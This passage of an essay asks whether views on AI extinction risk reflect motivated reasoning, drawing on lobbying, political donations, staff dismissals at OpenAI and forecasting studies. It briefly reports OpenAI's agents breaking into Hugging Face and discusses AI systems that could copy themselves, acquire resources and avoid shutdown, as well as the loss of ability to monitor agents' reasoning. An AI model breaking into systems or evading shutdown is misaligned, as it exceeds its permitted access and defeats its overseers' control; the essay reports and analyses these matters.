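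The letter is some evidence against solution aversion among staff. Signatories who still worked for the companies had a reason to oppose the bill, yet they accepted that the danger was real and supported the remedy. But signing was voluntary, so the signatories may have been unusually worried. OpenAI objected mainly to the remedy, which is consistent with either an honest disagreement about policy or a wish to avoid the expense.

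Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of Illinois's SB 315. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) explains that the bill requires large developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the requirements matched what leading developers already did voluntarily, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. OpenAI wanted other states to pass similar laws so that it would not have to follow many different ones. A trade group whose members include Google and Apple opposed the bill, objecting that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors.

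OpenAI therefore opposed a state law with burdensome obligations and later supported one with light obligations. Its view of the danger may have changed between 2024 and 2026, but the difference in obligations could explain its positions without such a change. A law that only requires what careful companies already do can still be useful, because it also binds careless companies and stops careful ones from dropping those practices when competition increases.

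The companies disagreed about talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, according to Semafor's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations asked for binding government standards and for Congress to let states pass stricter laws. Industry associations had supported a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

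### Anthropic's own bill

In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would also override some state laws.

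These terms fit the preference for undemanding remedies quite well. A month earlier, Amodei had written that the Hugging Face break-in should alarm every developer. By his account, it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so the government might have struggled to prove a large and imminent risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. He thought the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July.

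Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds in the company's draft bill came from existing California law and that the draft left out ideas the company was still working on, including how to slow the whole industry. He also promised to revise the part that would override state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Cimino and acknowledges that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which earlier rules did not.

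Anthropic had another possible reason for wanting a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. A company could therefore want the same clause in a bill because it distrusts the government or because it dislikes regulation. Giving Anthropic the option of an independent regulator that the president did not control would distinguish the two motives, since a company worried about abuse should accept stronger powers for that regulator, while one worried about cost should still resist them.

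In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The proposal would restrict Anthropic's main business far more than publishing safety plans does. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

By December, Congress had a bill that would put such limits into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. Whether Anthropic lobbies for this bill will be better evidence of what it is willing to give up than an essay in favour of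 slowing down.

Developers with similar stakes do not always agree about proposed rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic took a different position from the other two companies on one state's proposed law. The law would presumably cost all three about the same, so they probably differ in something else, such as how dangerous they think AI is or how they expect a public position to affect their reputation.

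### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign donations are better evidence than statements of which remedies people oppose, because they cost more. Much of the money went through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. The largest favouring light regulation was Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million that year, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them.

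A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

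The donations are weak evidence of whether the donors believe in the danger. A donor can fear that AI will escape human control and still oppose a law that he expects to fail or to help China. In December, Brockman, who had given millions to oppose strict regulation, joined Altman in calling for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. His public acceptance of the problem is more consistent with a dispute about remedies than with solution aversion.

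Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested about the campaign against Bores. In Bénabou's model, denial and realism spread mainly from managers to workers, but here the workers changed a manager's actions, though perhaps not his beliefs. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics and would not say why, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Zuckerberg also signed a voluntary White House agreement on AI safeguards. By then voters had turned against the industry, so both men may have been responding to public opinion rather than to new evidence about AI.

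### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that developers exaggerate the danger to make money. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing before Amodei called for a slowdown. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were building a "moat" against smaller competitors and using safety as the reason. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's AI testing centre, observed that the companies wanted to choose their own evaluators and were not asking for more oversight from the centre.

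A safety rule can help large companies by burdening their smaller competitors more. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 2% at one that earns $500 million. This advantage is a weaker explanation of why Anthropic and OpenAI supported the laws they did, because those laws exempt small companies. Illinois's law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a similar limit in the framework behind Anthropic's draft, although the framework also covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

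A general slowdown could also protect the leading developers by preserving their lead. Amodei wrote that pacing would let frontier developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. But Musk also supported the slowdown even though his company was among those behind, which is odd if the main purpose was to keep competitors behind.

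Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, rejects all these suspicions. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cites the AI Impacts survey, among other evidence, to argue that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. It is plausible that executives are sincere, since people without their incentives reach similar conclusions, but this does not establish that they are, because a company could repeat a widely held fear for commercial reasons.

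Alexander's best evidence is that some of the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote, so a stock market listing in 2026 cannot have caused their early statements. In 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that competition could lead developers to neglect safety and that they should cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

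The early statements are weaker evidence of why the companies warn so loudly now. A sincere belief can also be good for business, and executives can choose when to express it. OpenAI's former geopolitics lead, Sarah Shoker, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. It could have that effect even if everyone who talks about extinction is sincere.

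Alexander adds that a plot of this kind would be foolish. Public opinion has since given his view some support, as two-thirds of American voters thought by election day that AI would do society more harm than good. Companies can misjudge their own marketing, but they would have had to misjudge this campaign badly.

The best test for hype is whether developers are more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon reported the reverse, writing that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their behaviour is closer to mild strategic denial than to hype. But he is one witness arguing a case, and the colleagues who supported him were self-selected. Internal forecasts or board minutes would be better evidence, as they were for the tobacco and oil companies.

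### The belief that building AI makes it safer

People who work on AI despite thinking it could kill everyone have a strong motive to justify their work. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers in a dangerous job calm themselves by deciding that the job is safe. Amodei has apparently not done this, since he still warns of the danger after twelve years in the field. But he also believes that Anthropic makes the world safer by setting an example that competitors follow. He writes that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

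That belief could satisfy the same need. It lets a person accept the danger without having to leave, and the evidence for it is vague because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Theories of self-deception predict the most distortion in beliefs like this one. Amodei does offer evidence. For example, he says that job candidates told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for its safety practices, and that those companies then became more interested in the same practices. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He has billions of dollars at stake in how he weighs these two effects.

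Coxon's disagreement with his former employer was largely about this question. He and Amodei both think AI could be catastrophic, but Coxon thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly. A survey limited to the probability of extinction would not show this difference. Researchers could also ask employees whether the world would be safer if their company closed, then ask the same question of former employees who have sold their shares.

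### People who gave up their stake

If a vested interest were holding down people's estimates of the danger, those estimates should rise after they leave their companies. The best-known departures do not show this, because those people were already concerned before they left.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had already concluded that AI smarter than people might arrive much sooner than he once expected. Alexander counts him among the experts with no tie to a major AI company, but this is true only after his resignation. Hinton was also 75 and near the end of his career, so he had less to lose than a younger colleague.

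Daniel Kokotajlo had studied AI risk at non-profits before he joined OpenAI. He resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon explained his fears on the day he resigned, so he must have formed them while Anthropic was paying him. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

These cases show that people can accept an unwelcome conclusion despite having a large stake. They don't show how often a stake prevents this, because the public hears mainly about people who left in protest, while employees who persuaded themselves that everything was fine are presumably still at work. Those who left also lost their old incentives and gained new ones. Kokotajlo, for example, now leads an AI safety organisation, which would matter less if the danger turned out to be small.

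It would be better to compare people who left for reasons unrelated to safety, such as illness, redundancy or a partner's new job, with similar colleagues who stayed. If the leavers became more worried about AI over the following year than the colleagues who stayed, the job had probably been lowering their estimates of the risk. The leavers would have to answer anonymously, and ideally would no longer own shares in the company.

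### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All these inferences from what staff say depend on whether staff can speak freely. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job, and wrote that a manager told him he was losing that job because of how he had communicated with METR, without giving details, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.

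Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak believed OpenAI's real reason for firing him was that he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He believed all three researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's short-term interests.

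OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account. They said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces their statement, in which they also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They did not say what the further breach was.

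Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, documents that the three had criticised OpenAI or warned about AI in public before their dismissal. Balesni had written, while an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. So until October, staff could evidently express strong concern and keep their jobs, at least for a while.

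Wang said that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the company dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, and both had worked on a team for controlling superintelligent AI. The dismissals could be part of a pattern of punishing critics. But safety researchers may be more likely than other engineers to share information with outsiders, so a company that enforced its rules fairly might still dismiss more of them.

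Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking. The three researchers wrote that communications about their case had already discouraged former colleagues from doing so. If OpenAI's staff have said less about extinction since October, that would not show that they have become less worried about it.

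## Telling motivated scepticism from technical disagreement about AI

If fear of dismissal keeps employees of AI companies quiet, outsiders have to judge the dispute partly by the arguments. They also need to know how much people whose industry has nothing to lose disagree about AI. If they disagree widely, a sceptic's doubts may be unrelated to salary.

### Forecasters outside the industry

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, disease and nuclear weapons. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead. Participants argued in teams and could earn money for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what the others would forecast. The second reward replaced payment for accuracy, which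 nobody can check before 2100.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about one-eighth as likely as AI experts did, though few of them are likely to have had a career in AI to protect. They didn't object to remedies either. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave the largest share to reducing the risk from AI.

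Most of the disagreement between the groups remained when both assumed that advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and was still six times as high under this assumption.

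These figures are less precise than their decimal places make them look. In a separate test, discussed in readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

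### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether the two sides disagreed only because they had not talked for long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes their adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the opposing view.

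| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, asked at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several terrible outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

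An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The size of the gap is unsurprising, because the researchers picked people who disagreed. It is more interesting that the gap remained after the sceptics had worked for a median of 80 hours and the worried group for 31. The gap narrowed slightly, but little of that was due to the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

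Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the kind of ignorance that Field suspected among AI researchers probably does not explain their disagreement. The sceptics were not complacent either, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. They give the example of a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out at what she believes now:

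0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their minds. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. On average, though, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

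The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 demonstrated part of this danger, though breaking into a website does not show that a system could survive an attempt to shut it down. If the 11 sceptics still gave 0.12% after reading about the break-in, it would be reasonable to ask what kind of demonstration they would accept.

Opponents in other fields rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, and that few gave up their original theory.

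### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to look for the source of the dispute. They used language models to break each guest's argument into separate claims, then identified the claims on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. For extinction and similar risks, they analysed about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments.

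| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of the underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests mostly agreed about present facts and which outcomes would be terrible, but disagreed about forecasts and how AI would behave. LeCun, for example, expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, objects that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

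The result is consistent with an honest technical dispute, but motivated reasoning could also produce it. Forecasts are vaguer than facts, so they leave more room for self-deception. A guest who wanted AI to be safe could defend that belief more easily in an argument about 2040 than in one about last week's test result. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views, and they analysed guests' public statements, which may differ from what the guests privately think.

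People with no motive can also disagree when the evidence is vague. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling one at 1 in 6, and someone who counts every possible star puts it at 4 in 6. They have the same information, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

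### The case that AI will change the world slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known technical case against expecting sudden catastrophe. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but did not act like a separate species.

Their argument separates the stages of invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates with law firms. Invention is building a better language model, innovation is turning the model into a legal research tool, and diffusion is getting law firms everywhere to use the tool. Invention can be very fast while diffusion takes decades, because people have to reorganise their work and are especially cautious where mistakes could kill someone. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan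 on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls extinction a valid thing to worry about and says he is not an AI sceptic.

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, then asks where the growth and job losses are. Even a critic, oliviahelens, writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. She objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, whatever happens to jobs.

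A more serious objection on the question of danger is that an AI system may not have to spread through the economy to do harm. A developer's own agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so slow adoption in places like hospitals and law firms offered no protection. Developers also use their newest models to build the next ones, which avoids most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They can answer this last point with an August 2026 essay, listed on their page *At a glance*, which reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Their case against sudden danger therefore depends more than it did in 2025 on how long agents remain unable to do such research.

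### The case that language models have limits

LeCun's technical objection is that predicting text cannot give a machine an understanding of the physical world, a lasting memory or the ability to plan. He has also argued that small errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each step, and cannot recover, then:

chance of completing n steps correctly = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the model would complete 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never. If this were right, language models would be useless for long projects, including most ways of causing a catastrophe.

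The weak point is the assumption that the model cannot recover from its mistakes. A system that checks and corrects its work can finish a long task despite a fairly high error rate, much as people do. Recent results support this reply. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) notes that most forecasters expected AI to manage tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. It did so in April. Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September, although formal validation could take several years.

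LeCun could answer that these systems do more than predict text. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for success, let them reason for longer and connect them to other software. That answer would preserve his claim about pure language models, but if developers have found ways around a limit, it is no longer much reason to think their products are harmless. His objection about the physical world is stronger, because solving equations does not show that a system understands physical objects.

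### Who predicted the progress

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
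|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers asked in December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, awaiting formal validation |
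| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |

Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. Its forecasts for most other tests were also fairly close.

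Todd's results are a reason not to infer motives from errors. The superforecasters had no obvious reason to want AI to fail, yet they were among the least accurate, while the company leaders, who profit from high expectations, were among the most accurate. The leaders' interest in exaggerating progress may have offset the tendency to underestimate it that nearly everyone else showed.

### Why good forecasts of progress do not settle the danger

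It is tempting to conclude that people who foresaw the progress must also be right about the danger. But a forecast of catastrophe has two parts. If only very capable AI could cause one, then:

chance of catastrophe = chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe given such AI

In the adversarial collaboration, both groups put the first factor at about 90% by 2100. Dividing each group's final estimate by that figure gives a second factor of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. The groups therefore disagree almost entirely about what capable AI would do, and a mathematics score provides little evidence about that.

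The tournament's first results fit this reasoning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI actually made on four mathematics and language tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. But across all 38 settled questions, on subjects from AI to hydrogen prices, participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about existential risk.

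Some people also worry about AI because they think it is less capable than its makers claim. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls forecasts of imminent AGI wildly wrong, but fears that governments will cause many deaths by using unreliable AI in war.

The speed of progress still matters to the second factor, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A sceptic who was reassured mainly by slow progress should be more worried now, while one who always expected rapid progress and thought people would control the result has less reason to change their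 view.

### What a motive can show

A motive affects how far to trust someone's word, but not whether an argument is sound. The diet-food industry had an obvious motive to defend saccharin, and it was right. If LeCun says only that he has thought about the danger and it is small, it is reasonable to consider that he runs an AI company. If he says that gradual progress will leave time for countermeasures, other people can examine that claim without knowing who pays him.

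Motives matter when an argument is selective, because a person with a stake can make five true points and leave out the sixth. The remedy is to look for what is missing. A list of the speaker's investments can usefully guide that search but can't replace it.

The same accusation can be made just as easily against people who warn about AI. If the danger proved small, safety researchers could lose funding, friends and a sense of purpose. Marcus argues that predictions of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and made them rich. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses industry "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sceptics have reputations at stake too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and their credibility would suffer if AI took over the world.

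There is some evidence of bias among people who warn about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants in the 2022 tournament who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong.

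The first finding can be explained without motivated reasoning, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 should give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The second is harder to explain that way, but people often assume that others share their opinions, whether or not they have a motive to. An explanation that fits both sides equally well doesn't help us choose between them, so it is more useful to look for behaviour that we would expect from either bias or honest disagreement, but not from both.

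### Checks on a sceptic and a warner

Five checks can help distinguish motivated scepticism from technical disagreement. LeCun and Hinton make a good comparison because they did the same kind of research but disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

One test is whether a person's estimate of the danger would change if the proposed response were different. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, comes close to a real example. It responds to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence and rejects the fear of extinction, but calls for experts to test and approve the most powerful systems. Because it accepts this fairly strict remedy, a general dislike of regulation probably doesn't explain its doubt about the danger.

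LeCun could consider a remedy that would help his company, AMI Labs, such as public money for the alternatives to language models it is developing. Hinton could consider one that a person worried about AI would hate, such as giving one government sole control of advanced AI. In both cases, the question must be how dangerous AI would be if nobody acted. Nobody appears to have asked either man these questions, so the most direct check on solution aversion has the least evidence.

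One test for motivated scepticism is whether someone demands as much of reassuring evidence as of alarming evidence, as a fair reader would. In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun forecast that people would have AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also drew a historical analogy, arguing that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. If he accepts these arguments, he can't dismiss a warning just because it is a forecast or rests on an analogy, such as the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. He may have good reasons to prefer his own analogy, but he would have to give them.

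People who warn about AI can fail this check too. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to keeping complex software free of bugs for a century or more. That is a good argument that safety can't be guaranteed, but it does not show that disaster is likely, since people rely on many things that nobody can guarantee. Hinton has also accepted weak evidence. In 2016 he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his later admission that his idea of the job came from one former student, who disliked people and only read scans. But Hinton was overestimating the usefulness of a technology he had helped to invent, which looks more like enthusiasm than fear.

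**Dated forecasts and bets can help distinguish motivated scepticism from technical disagreement.** Hinton has explained that his forecast about radiologists failed because cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and because radiologists do more than read scans. He was partly right about the technology, since regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but wrong about its effect on the world. His warnings about extinction also depend on predicting AI's effects.

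LeCun has made the opposite mistake. In January 2022 he said on the same podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Little more than a year later, language models were answering such questions correctly. According to Todd, Gary Marcus made a similar mistake when he called a 2025 prediction about AI's progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". These forecasts all concern abilities or jobs, so they are better evidence of overconfidence than of who is right about extinction.

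Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so a sceptic who bets against them has to pay in advance. Suppose the sceptic lends $100 now to someone who warns of extinction, and the warner repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a warner who sees a 20% chance of extinction by then should accept any repayment below $125, because he sees only an 80% chance of having to make it. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% should accept any repayment above about $100.10. If either refuses every sum between those two, he may not believe the probability he stated, or he may not trust the other to pay.

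**One sign of motivated scepticism is that the objections change while the conclusion stays the same.** A sceptic might think catastrophe requires three unlikely things, each with a 20% chance even if the others happen. His estimate should be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one of them happens, it should rise to 4%. If he instead finds a new obstacle each time one of them happens and stays at 0.8%, he is probably choosing reasons to fit the answer.

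The limits LeCun claimed for language models have weakened, and he still has "zero concerns" about extinction. His arguments about gradual progress and countermeasures do not require language models to be weak, and he was making them by 2024, so his lack of concern may not be motivated scepticism, even though it looks like it. Without a series of numerical estimates from him, nobody can tell whether he became less confident when one of his arguments weakened. If "zero" is meant as a literal probability, no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule.

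Hinton does better here because he has changed his view, becoming more alarmed when he decided that AI smarter than people might arrive much sooner than he had expected. This does not show that he would become less worried if the evidence turned reassuring, although his admission about radiologists shows that he can back down on a smaller question.

**Comparing someone's views before and after a change of job can help show whether they depend on an employer's interests.** LeCun kept his doubts when he moved from Meta to AMI Labs, so they do not depend on Meta's interests in particular. But both jobs gave him a stake in AI, and his new company benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Hinton was already worried when he left Google, so resigning did not cause his fears. Google's money did not prevent them either, though it might have delayed them. In the courtroom experiments,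 students stayed biased after their roles had ended, so someone who keeps the same opinion after giving up every financial interest may still be defending a position that the old job helped to form.
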